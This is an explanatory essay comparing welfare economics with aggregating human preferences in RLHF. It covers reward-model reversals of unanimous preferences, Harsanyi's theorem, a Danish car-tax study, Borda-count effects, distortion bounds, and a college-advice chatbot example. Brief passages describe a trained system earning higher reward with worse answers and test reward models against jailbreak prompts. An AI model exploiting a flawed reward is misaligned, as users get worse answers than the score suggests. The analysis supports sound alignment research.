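Most standard families of utility functions fail even this. In one of them, a person's willingness to gamble a given percentage of what they have doesn't depend on how much they have, and $a$ measures their caution. Suppose two people with $a=0.2$ and $a=0.8$ share every outcome and are weighted equally. Their average utility implies a caution of about 0.76 when the shared amount is 0.01, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.24 when it is 100. Each utility function in the family has the same caution at every amount, so none of them matches this average.

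Average utility always exists for a shared outcome, so the theorem does not rule out an aggregate. It shows only that this average is usually not the utility function of any single person of the assumed type. That is a serious problem for an economist whose model has one taste parameter, but less so for an AI developer, because a neural network can represent very complicated functions. However, a developer who fits a network to pooled comparisons may not get average utility.

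### Predicting purchases and choosing answers

An economist who wants to forecast how much petrol people will buy after a tax rise needs only a positive representative consumer, and can later check the forecast against sales. Deciding whether the tax is worthwhile requires a normative one. Economists can often stop at the positive one, which is easier to obtain, but a developer who trains a language model to maximize a reward model cannot, because the training uses the reward model to rank answers. Predicting annotators' choices well is much like matching total demand, and Jerison's example shows that an aggregate can match demand perfectly and still rank outcomes wrongly. The warning therefore matters more for value learning than for most of the economics it comes from.

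This mechanism does not apply to annotators. Carla and David bought less meat because a higher price had made them poorer, but annotators face no prices and have no budget to spend on the answers they prefer. A reward model can therefore contradict every annotator's preferences only for some other reason.

According to Rawat, Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can rank two answers against the preference of every annotator if the model is a weighted sum of fixed features and the developer fits it with the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues point out that every standard voting rule respects a unanimous preference.

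A small variation on the proof shows how this happens. Suppose the reward model can use only an answer's length and its accuracy, and annotators compare every pair of these answers:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Utility to 60% of annotators (length + accuracy) | Utility to 40% of annotators (−length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The majority prefers Z to Y and Y to X, and the minority prefers the reverse, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores therefore put Y halfway between X and Z. Length rises in equal steps but accuracy does not, so the fitted reward depends on length alone, even though most annotators value accuracy and nobody dislikes it.

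Suppose we now add a copy of each answer, made 0.001 shorter and 0.002 more accurate. Everyone prefers the copies, the majority for their accuracy and the minority for their brevity. The differences are too small to change the fit much, and the reward model still gives the originals higher scores because they are longer. This population even meets Jackson and Yariv's condition for shared outcomes. Its true average utility gives length a weight of 0.2 and accuracy a weight of 0.6, so it ranks every copy above its original.

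As in Jerison's first example, the annotators lose almost nothing from a wrong ranking of near-copies. But a system trained to maximize this reward would earn more reward by writing an answer with length 1 and accuracy −2, which both groups consider a full point worse than X.

The restricted reward function is more to blame than disagreement among annotators. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) contains a case with one annotator and three answers in which limiting the size of the weights is enough to reverse a preference. If the reward model could give each answer its own score, and all annotators compared every pair, a unanimous preference would always survive. No developer can collect such data, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Real reward models have far more than two features, which makes such crude reversals less likely,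 but these models must also generalize from a limited set of comparisons.

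## The Danish car tax and alignment as welfare economics: aggregating in order to choose

Economists combine people's choices to predict totals. In welfare economics, the study of which outcomes are better for people, they also combine preferences to recommend one policy over another. If they do this routinely, economics and value learning differ less in purpose than the BART forecast suggests.

### Swapping one car tax for another

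Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. In 2019 the registration tax, charged when a new car is bought, was as high as 150% for most models. At a flat 150%, a car priced at 100,000 kroner before tax would cost 250,000. The tax leads people to keep old cars for longer. Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, asked what would happen if Denmark lowered this tax and raised the tax on fuel.

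The tax had varied little, so the team could not look up how drivers had responded to a lower one. Instead, it estimated drivers' preferences under the existing taxes and simulated their choices under others. Rust, who worked on the study, and Rawat compare this to crash testing a policy on a computer before trying it on people.

The data were nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying, selling or scrapping cars, or going without. The model assumes that people look ahead when they make these decisions, and it uses the logit formula to calculate the probability of each option. It adds up the probabilities, as McFadden's team did for trains, then adjusts used-car prices until as many people want to buy cars of each age as want to sell them. The BART forecast didn't need this last step, because one commuter's choice to take the train didn't change the fare for another.

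*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* varies both tax rates together. For each combination, its replication code calculates tax revenue, CO2 emissions and social surplus. Social surplus usually means drivers' gains, measured in money, plus tax revenue, minus costs to others such as pollution.

Lowering the registration tax alone would raise total tax revenue. If the rate on the 100,000-kroner car fell from 150% to 100%, the state would collect a third less on each sale, so it would break even if sales rose by half, or by less if the additional cars brought in enough fuel tax. According to *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, lowering the registration tax while raising the fuel tax would increase total welfare, revenue and the number of people with cars. It would also make the cars on the road newer and reduce driving and emissions.

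The result for emissions is the least secure. An earlier version, *Equilibrium trade in automobile markets* (2019), simulated a revenue-neutral tax swap using a simpler model calibrated to Danish data. Consumers gained substantially, but CO2 emissions also rose substantially because more people bought cars and chose bigger ones. The two versions differ in the model and the size of the tax changes, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the result.

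Rawat and Rust write that the swap would benefit most Danes, while the article reports a gain in aggregate welfare. Both may be true, but neither implies the other. If one person gains 100,000 kroner and nine lose 5,000 each, the total rises by 55,000 but most people are worse off. The study also compares markets that have already adjusted to each tax, so it leaves out losses from the change itself. For example, a driver who bought a car just before the reform would probably see its resale value fall.

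The calculation also assumes that drivers' choices reflect their interests, which may be wrong for fuel. In 2012 Hyundai and Kia corrected the official fuel economy of 1.6 million cars. As Gillingham recounts in the NBER's *Assessing Environmental Regulation in Automobile Markets*, used prices of cars with a lowered rating fell by just under $300. This implied that buyers valued a dollar of future fuel savings at only 11 to 33 cents, although some studies using other methods reach different results. If Danish buyers also pay too little attention to fuel costs, a calculation based on their purchases will understate how much a fuel tax hurts them.

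### Harsanyi's theorem

The Danish reform would help some people and hurt others, so a recommendation has to weigh their gains and losses against each other. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing this by adding up utilities. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain, and has three conditions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
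- Society, or a planner acting for it, also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function $W$.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Harsanyi showed that society's function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant:

$$W(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility from outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. If society must also prefer an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, all the weights can be positive.

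A small example shows where the addition comes from. Ida and Omar each want a parking space and don't care whether the other gets one. In one lottery, a coin toss decides which of them gets a space. In another, it decides whether both get one or neither does. Ida and Omar each have a 50% chance of a space in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the lotteries, and society must be too. The value to society of a space for Ida alone plus the value of a space for Omar alone must therefore equal the value of spaces for both plus the value of spaces for neither. If spaces for neither have a value of zero, the value of spaces for both is the sum of the values of a space for each alone. The proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) extends this comparison to any number of people and outcomes.

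Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the second lottery, because it always leaves Ida and Omar equal. Harsanyi's third condition rules out this preference for society when Ida and Omar don't share it. Whether that is reasonable is one of the main disputes about the theorem.

The other concerns the weights, which the theorem leaves open. Ida's choices between lotteries can reveal that a bicycle stand is worth half as much to Ida as a parking space, but not whether a parking space is worth more to Ida than to Omar. If we multiply all of Ida's utilities by ten, they describe Ida's choices just as well, but Ida counts ten times as much in an unweighted sum. Giving everybody equal weight therefore means nothing until someone decides, using more than people's choices, how one person's units compare with another's.

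### What total consumer surplus takes for granted

Economists often avoid the question by measuring everyone's gains in money. A buyer's consumer surplus is the most that person would have paid for something, minus the price. Total consumer surplus adds these amounts together, which looks neutral because a dollar is the same for everyone. In the simplest model, an extra dollar always adds $\alpha_i$ to person $i$'s utility, so the total is

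$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\alpha_i}$$

This is Harsanyi's sum with a weight of $1/\alpha_i$ for each person. Someone to whom a dollar matters twice as much gets half the weight. The Danish team's 2019 model includes a parameter like $\alpha_i$ for the importance of money, and the team notes that a high value can be interpreted as being poor. An economist who converts everyone's gains from a tax reform into kroner therefore gives poorer drivers less weight, unless the economist corrects for this.

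Peitler and Schlag show that the total also depends on using money as the unit. Suppose a concert ticket is worth $3 to Ida and 50 cents to Omar, and we can give either Ida a ticket or Omar $2. Measured in dollars, Ida would gain 3 and Omar 2, so the ticket is better. Measured in tickets, Ida would gain 1 and Omar 4, so the money is better, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Their longer example is about a firm that sells the same product to students and adults. The government can let the firm charge each group a different price or make it charge everybody the same. With the demand curves Peitler and Schlag assume, and no production costs, the firm would choose these prices:

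| Policy | Student price | Adult price | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Sum of rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $20 | $35 | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.50 |
| One price | $30 | $30 | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.39 |

Total surplus is higher under a single price. The adults gain $18,750 from it and the students lose $7,500, so it meets the Kaldor criterion, because the adults could compensate the students and still be better off. But governments seldom arrange such payments, and without them the students are worse off.

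Peitler and Schlag propose rescaling utilities so that each person's worst possible outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. The best outcome here is a price of zero, which would give the students $40,000 of surplus and the adults $245,000. Separate prices give each group 25% of its maximum, while a single price gives the students about 6% and the adults about 33%. The sum of the rescaled utilities is therefore higher under separate prices if the groups are equally large, but higher under a single price if fewer than about 29% of the customers are students.

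An example from the economist David Pearce makes the rescaling appealing. Four of five children prefer option X to option Y because it gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but under X the fifth child dies. X would win a vote. If the possible outcomes for every child include death, one extra toy is a tiny part of the range from worst to best, and the rescaled sum is higher for Y. An annotator's choice between two answers is like a vote between X and Y because it doesn't show how much is at stake for that person.

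However, rescaling is no more neutral than using money. In the pricing example, it would give a student who barely wants the product the same weight as one who urgently needs it, because it counts the gap between each student's worst and best possible outcomes as 1. The weights also depend on which outcomes the economist considers possible.

Even the choice of whose gains to average can be contentious. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) revisits a well-known study of the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s. The original study calculated the payment that would offset the effect on each household and reported an average of $317 "for those who purchased a car." The 2024 paper, which looks at other measures of welfare, interprets that phrase as households with at least a 70% probability of buying one.

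Economists can limit themselves to conclusions that follow from people's past purchases and a few assumptions, such as that people prefer more to less, as Chambers and Echenique (2022) do in *Empirical Welfare Economics*. Their method can sometimes show that a policy fails the Kaldor criterion, but the ranking it gives is typically very incomplete. A government that wants a full ranking of tax reforms has to add a judgment about weights.

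### Summarising an AI system by its impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to AI systems in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They treat alignment, the task of making an AI system respect people's preferences, as a problem in welfare economics. They ask how much each person gains or loses from the system's behaviour and which behaviour gives the highest weighted total of those gains and losses.

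In their model, the system repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two answers to a question. A list of numbers describes each option's features. Let $d_z$ be the features of the first option minus those of the second in choice $z$, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is

$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[d_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

where the average covers all the choices the system will face in use. The impact is a vector, with one number per feature. Each number tells us how much more of that feature people get than they would if the system tossed a coin.

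For example, suppose answers differ only in detail and warmth, and users ask two questions equally often. On the first question, one answer has two more units of detail than the other and one less of warmth, and the system picks it 90% of the time. On the second, one answer has one more unit of each, and the system picks it 70% of the time. The first question contributes 0.8 units of detail and −0.4 of warmth, and the second contributes 0.2 of each. The system's impact is the average of these contributions, 0.5 units of detail and −0.1 of warmth.

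Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utility is linear, so a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. If $\theta_n$ lists person $n$'s weights, the gain from getting the first option instead of the second is $\theta_n\cdot d_z$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. These weights stay the same from one choice to the next, so we can take them outside the average:

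$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\theta_n\cdot d_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]=\theta_n\cdot\psi$$

A person who gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3 gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 compared with coin tosses. Someone with the same weight on detail but a weight of 6 on warmth loses 0.1. These calculations don't require the individual answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the impact with quantities of goods delivered to everyone, and the weights with how much each person values another unit of each good.

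Total welfare is linear in the impact too, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify a weighted sum. The best system under this measure always picks the option that people value more on average, whereas standard RLHF reproduces how often annotators choose each option.

A developer can also set a floor on harm, such as requiring that nobody do worse than they would under coin tosses. The best system that meets the floors also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight on people who would otherwise fall below theirs. In this framework, promising to protect someone therefore amounts to choosing weights that Harsanyi left open.

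### Kidneys, food donations, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on four existing datasets in which people had decided who should receive a kidney, where donated food should go, which chatbot answer was better, and whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They estimated each participant's weights from that person's choices, then calculated how each person would fare under different ways of combining the weights, assuming that the system would face the same choices as the participants.

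The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators, and the team reduced each answer to 15 features. Some annotators were worse off than they would have been under coin tosses, whether the system maximized total welfare, followed standard RLHF or used a lottery rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting preferences. Floors limited these losses, but stricter floors lowered average welfare. The loss to everyone else came from protecting a small number of annotators.

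People wanted different things in the crash and chatbot data, while in the kidney and food data they mostly wanted similar things but differed in how strongly. Under the lottery rule, a small group with very strong preferences can in theory lose far more than the majority gains, but in these four datasets the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

Differences in strength are hard to interpret, however, because the Bradley–Terry formula infers strength from consistency. If one person chooses one type of answer over another 95% of the time and a second person does so 73% of the time, the formula assigns the first about three times the utility difference. The first person may care three times as much, or may have read the answers more carefully. An unweighted sum gives that person more influence in either case. Estimating everybody's preferences separately therefore doesn't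 solve the problem of comparing Ida's units with Omar's.

The mathematics also assumes, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge, that utility is linear in a fixed set of features. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can represent a combination, such as detail with warmth. But if the features omit something people care about, such as accuracy, a floor may hold in the calculation while people are harmed in practice. The researchers don't claim that 15 features are enough for a chatbot, and training may also change how the system represents answers.

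The second assumption is that the developer knows, at least approximately, which choices the system will face. Suppose the first question in the example above becomes three times as common as the second. The system answers each question as before, but its impact changes from (0.5, −0.1) to (0.65, −0.25), and the person who gave warmth a weight of 3 goes from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 0.1.

### Who makes the choice

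Welfare economists also aggregate in order to choose, so purpose alone doesn't separate economics from value learning. The two fields still differ in what happens between the aggregate and the choice.

Political parties, not the Danish study, set Denmark's car taxes. In December 2020, between the study's first and final versions, they negotiated a new system in which taxes rise with a car's CO2 emissions. CleanTechnica's *New Danish Vehicle Taxes Finally In Place* (2020) reports that taxes rose on some cars and fell on others, and that the Danish motorists' association had its own view of the deal. The Danish Ministry of Taxation also has its own method for assessing changes to car taxes, *Regnemetode ved afgiftsændringer for personbiler*, which covers how the effects are distributed among people. Vehicle taxes other than those on fuel raised about 19.2 billion kroner in 2024, or 0.7% of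 GDP, so politicians have good reason to examine such changes closely.

Politicians can also look at welfare, revenue and emissions separately, and could reject the swap even if it had the highest total, because they doubted the emissions estimate or thought the weights unfair to poor drivers. In RLHF, the training process adjusts the language model towards higher scores without anyone checking whether a particular increase in the score reflects a better answer. Developers test the finished model and decide whether to release it, but they can examine only a small sample of what it might write.

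Alignment also involves far more options than the car tax. If each of the two Danish tax rates could be any whole percentage from 0 to 200, there would be about 40,000 combinations, and the results would fit on a single map. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many for anyone to check. Searching more options also makes errors in the score more harmful. In the earlier example of ten equally good routes, the highest score was about 1.5 too high on average. With a million options and the same random errors, it would be about 4.9 too high.

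This is a difference of degree, since economists could also let a computer search for the tax system with the highest estimated welfare. The absence of a human decision is more distinctive, but it isn't inevitable. The impact framework covers only choices between two given options, not the search through possible texts. But it lets a developer calculate who would gain and lose under several sets of weights and floors before training a model on any of them. Somebody could then choose among a few named alternatives, as the Danish parties did. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should choose, but point out that developers already make part of the choice when they decide who joins the pool of annotators.

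## A college-advice chatbot trained on pooled comparisons

Even if the pool of annotators matches the users, combining their comparisons can badly hurt a minority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers describe the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change helps the majority slightly but does much greater harm to students who need the grant to afford college.

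### Essay tips or grant information

The utilities below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the chatbot can offer either essay tips or grant information, and utilities run from 0 to 1.

| Users | Share of users | Utility of essay tips | Utility of grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower-income students | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

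If the annotators are a representative sample of these users and always pick what they prefer, 80% of them choose essay tips. The reward model fits this perfectly by scoring essay tips ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than grant information, so it exactly predicts the share of users who would choose each answer. But a system that maximizes the score gives everyone essay tips, for an average utility of 0.50. Giving everyone grant information would yield 0.60, and giving each group its favourite would yield 0.68.

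The KL penalty helps only slightly. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\lambda=1$, the trained model gives essay tips 80% of the time and grant information 20% of the time. The average utility is then 0.52, because the students who need grant information are no more likely than other students to get it. With $\lambda=0.1$, the odds in favour of essay tips rise to about a million to one.

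Unlike Jerison's representative consumer, this reward model never gives the higher score to a response that every user likes less. It scores essay tips above grant information because 80% of users prefer them, though those users gain only 0.1 each and the other 20% lose 0.9 each. Grant information is better on average whenever lower-income students make up more than 10% of users, but a model trained on pooled comparisons scores it higher only when they make up more than half.

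### Why pooled comparisons lose strength of preference

With more than two answers, the pooled fit follows a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is how often it wins, averaged over the answers it is compared with. For $m$ answers,

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}P(a\text{ over }b)$$

where a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers in exactly this order. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give every answer its own score.

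The proof rests on a property of maximum likelihood that also appeared in the BART model, where it made predicted shares match actual ones. Here it forces each answer's predicted win rate to equal its actual one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=BC(a)$$

The left side rises with $r_a$, the score of answer $a$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

If people always pick the answer they prefer, a person's contribution to an answer's Borda count depends only on how many other answers that person ranks below it. The lower-income student's gap of 0.9 therefore counts no more than the higher-income student's gap of 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can also be useful, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

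The pooled ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails for the chatbot because the students who value grant information far above the average also value essay tips far below it.

A better analysis of the same choices would not solve the problem. Suppose essay tips were worth 0.9 to higher-income students instead of 0.6. Every choice would stay the same, but essay tips would now average 0.74 and be the better answer to give everyone. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell which of the two populations made them.

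Inconsistent annotators reveal a little more. Suppose each student chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by $\beta$, which measures how reliably choices follow utility. At $\beta=2$, higher-income students pick essay tips only 55% of the time, but lower-income students pick grant information 86% of the time, so grant information wins 53% of all comparisons. At $\beta=10$, the higher-income students choose more reliably, and essay tips win 58% of all comparisons. The winner changes when $\beta$ is about 5.

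*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the loss of strength as a change in people's weights. It assumes that utility is linear in an answer's features and that the differences in features between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit is then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's utilities. A person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the person picks the first answer of a pair. Someone who is always at 50% has a weight of 0.25, and someone who is always at 95% or 5% has a weight of about 0.05. As a person's preferences get stronger, their utilities grow but their weight shrinks, so their influence levels off.

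Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups and summaries of three lengths. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the opposite preferences, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either. A system that maximizes the fitted score would write medium summaries every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this effect, and not only safety training, may explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

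Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled choices. If a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A reward model with more features can avoid the reversals that come from considering only length and accuracy, but it cannot fit a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that more detailed representations can expose more of these cycles, because they distinguish answers that a simpler model would treat as the same.

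### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income. Their method, distributional preference learning, can reveal that hidden context matters without identifying it. Each answer gets a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

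$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The width of the curve affects how much an answer's win rate depends on its opponent. An answer that everyone finds fairly good usually beats poor answers and loses to excellent ones. An answer that half of the annotators love and half hate wins about half of its comparisons, whether the opponent is poor or excellent. A wide curve can produce this flat pattern, which is impossible with a single score. The method needs comparisons among several answers because, with only essay tips and grant information, an 80% win rate could come from two narrow curves close together or two wide ones further apart.

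The researchers tested the method on a public dataset that mixes two kinds of comparison. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of them and the more harmless answer in the other half. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness ones. That share fell to 53% for the mixture, even though the model had no information about which kind each comparison was.

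They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model fitted to the mixture preferred the harmful answer on 25% of these prompts. The better of two distributional models did so on 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of estimated scores. That model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the scoring method, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time without it.

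A cautious score would also rank grant information above essay tips for the college chatbot, since the lowest utility is 0.5 for grant information and 0.1 for essay tips. But it would still do so if lower-income students made up only 5% of users, even though essay tips would then have the higher average utility.

### Distortion in the worst case

Gölz and colleagues calculate how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. They let utilities range from 0 to 1 and assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the multiplier $\beta$. For a method $f$ with unlimited comparisons,

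$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{D}\ \frac{\max_{\pi}U_D(\pi)}{U_D(\pi_f)}$$

Here $D$ is a population of users, $U_D(\pi)$ is its average utility from model $\pi$, and $\pi_f$ is the model that the method produces. The $\sup$ is the largest ratio over all populations. If the developer limits the KL divergence from the starting model, the best model is subject to the same limit, and the $\sup$ is also taken over all starting models and limits. For the college chatbot, the ratio is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, whenever RLHF results in essay tips for everyone.

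Many of the results depend on one quantity:

$$\kappa=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa$. The value of $\kappa$ is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 5.0 at $\beta=10$, and it approaches $\beta/2$ as $\beta$ grows.

To see why, let $\beta=10$ and suppose that 10% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at about 0.022. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, because even a very strong preference cannot raise the probability of a choice above 100%. The first answer has an average utility of 0.10 and the others only 0.02, but the comparisons don't show this difference.

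Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, doesn't use scores and instead selects a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. This mix must at least tie with the one that has the highest average utility, so its average utility can't be too far below the highest. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds $\kappa$.

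| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ |
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most $\kappa^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't mean a better result in every case. With only two answers, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, so at $\beta=10$ it would also give every student essay tips.

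The exponential result comes from an unusual combination of circumstances. Let $\beta=10$ and suppose the chatbot has three possible answers: a detailed edit of the student's essay, general essay tips, and details of a rare scholarship. Three students in 10,000 value the scholarship at 1 and the other two answers at 0. The rest of the students value the edit at 1, the tips at 0.1 and the scholarship at 0. Nearly every comparison includes the edit, and the edit nearly always wins. The scholarship beats it about 3.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the few students who value the scholarship, and the tips beat it about 2.7 times in 10,000. The scholarship therefore gets a higher score than the tips.

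This would be harmless if the trained model could write the edit, which scores highest. But suppose the starting model almost never writes it, and the KL limit keeps the trained model from writing it much more often. Training then shifts the model from tips to the scholarship, and average utility falls to about 0.0003 when it could have been about 0.1. More direct comparisons between tips and the scholarship would have prevented this, but they are too rare to affect the scores.

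### The reply from Oko and colleagues

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the starting model produces. The earlier paper, which shares Nika Haghtalab as a coauthor, had left open how RLHF performs without such a mismatch.

The new analysis covers RLHF with clipped rewards, which limit how extreme a score can be. Let $B$ be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting model. Over a range of penalty strengths that Oko and colleagues describe as representative, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from slower-growing factors. The logarithm keeps the effect of a mismatch fairly mild. If annotators see an answer 1,000 times as often as the starting model writes it, the logarithm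 is only 6.9. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF can then produce a model that is nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This is more optimistic than the theorem, which compares RLHF with the best guarantee available from anonymous choices. When $\beta=10$, that guarantee allows the best possible model to be five times as good as the one produced. The college chatbot has no mismatch if both answers are equally common in the comparisons and under the starting model. Even then, at $\beta=10$, RLHF delivers 0.50 when 0.60 is possible.

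The two papers are consistent with each other, and how much the exponential result matters depends on how developers collect comparisons. The mismatch is small if annotators compare fresh answers from the starting model, but it may be large if developers reuse comparisons of answers from other models.

### Asking annotators for more than a choice

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices. But they show that an approximate correction is possible if the developer knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same annotator. The developer can then see how much people's preferences vary, and so how far the pooled fit is likely to be from the average.

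If a representative of every group judges each pair, a developer can learn the best model for average utility from the unanimous verdicts alone. Suppose $\beta=10$ and each panel has four higher-income students and one lower-income student. Only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, but 99% of the unanimous panels choose grant information. The four higher-income students are nearly indifferent, so occasionally they all pick it, whereas the lower-income student almost never picks essay tips. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three groups, no correct method that trains the language model directly on such verdicts can learn anything from the split panels. A developer can use the split panels by fitting a separate reward model to each group, but this takes more training and storage.

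Those separate reward models could also serve a different goal. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the alternatives Rawat lists, maximizes the utility of the worst-off group. It would choose grant information for the college chatbot, because the worst-off group would then get 0.5 instead of 0.1. Shirali and colleagues object that choices do not reveal which group is worst off. Adding 1 to all of a group's utilities changes none of its choices but may change which group is worst off.

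The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no information about annotators. It uses only the direction of each choice and fits scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the method ranks answers correctly. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The preferences in the college example are far from symmetric, so the sign estimator would still favour essay tips.

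People also tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for each option accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The model gives the Bradley–Terry formula if one ignores the timing. At $\beta=10$, it implies that lower-income students would decide about four times as fast as higher-income ones. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice.

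This requires everyone to have the same threshold. Otherwise, a careful annotator who waits for more evidence would seem to have weaker preferences than a hasty one, so the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's returns in a different form. The method also has to separate the time spent reading two long answers from the time spent choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. The standard datasets for training chatbots do not yet record response times.

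### Income weights shoppers, and recruitment weights annotators

Shoppers' weights in total demand depend on their incomes, which the economist takes as given, but a developer influences annotators' weights by deciding whom to recruit and what to ask. Rawat warns that pooling the judgments of unrepresentative contractors produces a model that follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Gârbacea notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) that the judgments of a few thousand people, most of them English-speaking, Western and educated, can shape a model that serves billions.

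Representative recruitment would not help the college chatbot, because a representative sample of its users favours essay tips by 80 to 20. The developer would have to recruit lower-income students until they made up more than half of the annotators, or count each of their comparisons more than four times. Either would be much easier than redistributing a country's income, but the developer would need to know which students are lower-income and decide that they should count for more.

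Income is hardly a fair weight either, but spending partly reflects how strongly people want things. A student who badly needs a guide to grants can pay more for it and buy less of something else, but an annotator with the same need can only choose the answer that中 contains this information, and that choice is recorded the same way as a slight preference.

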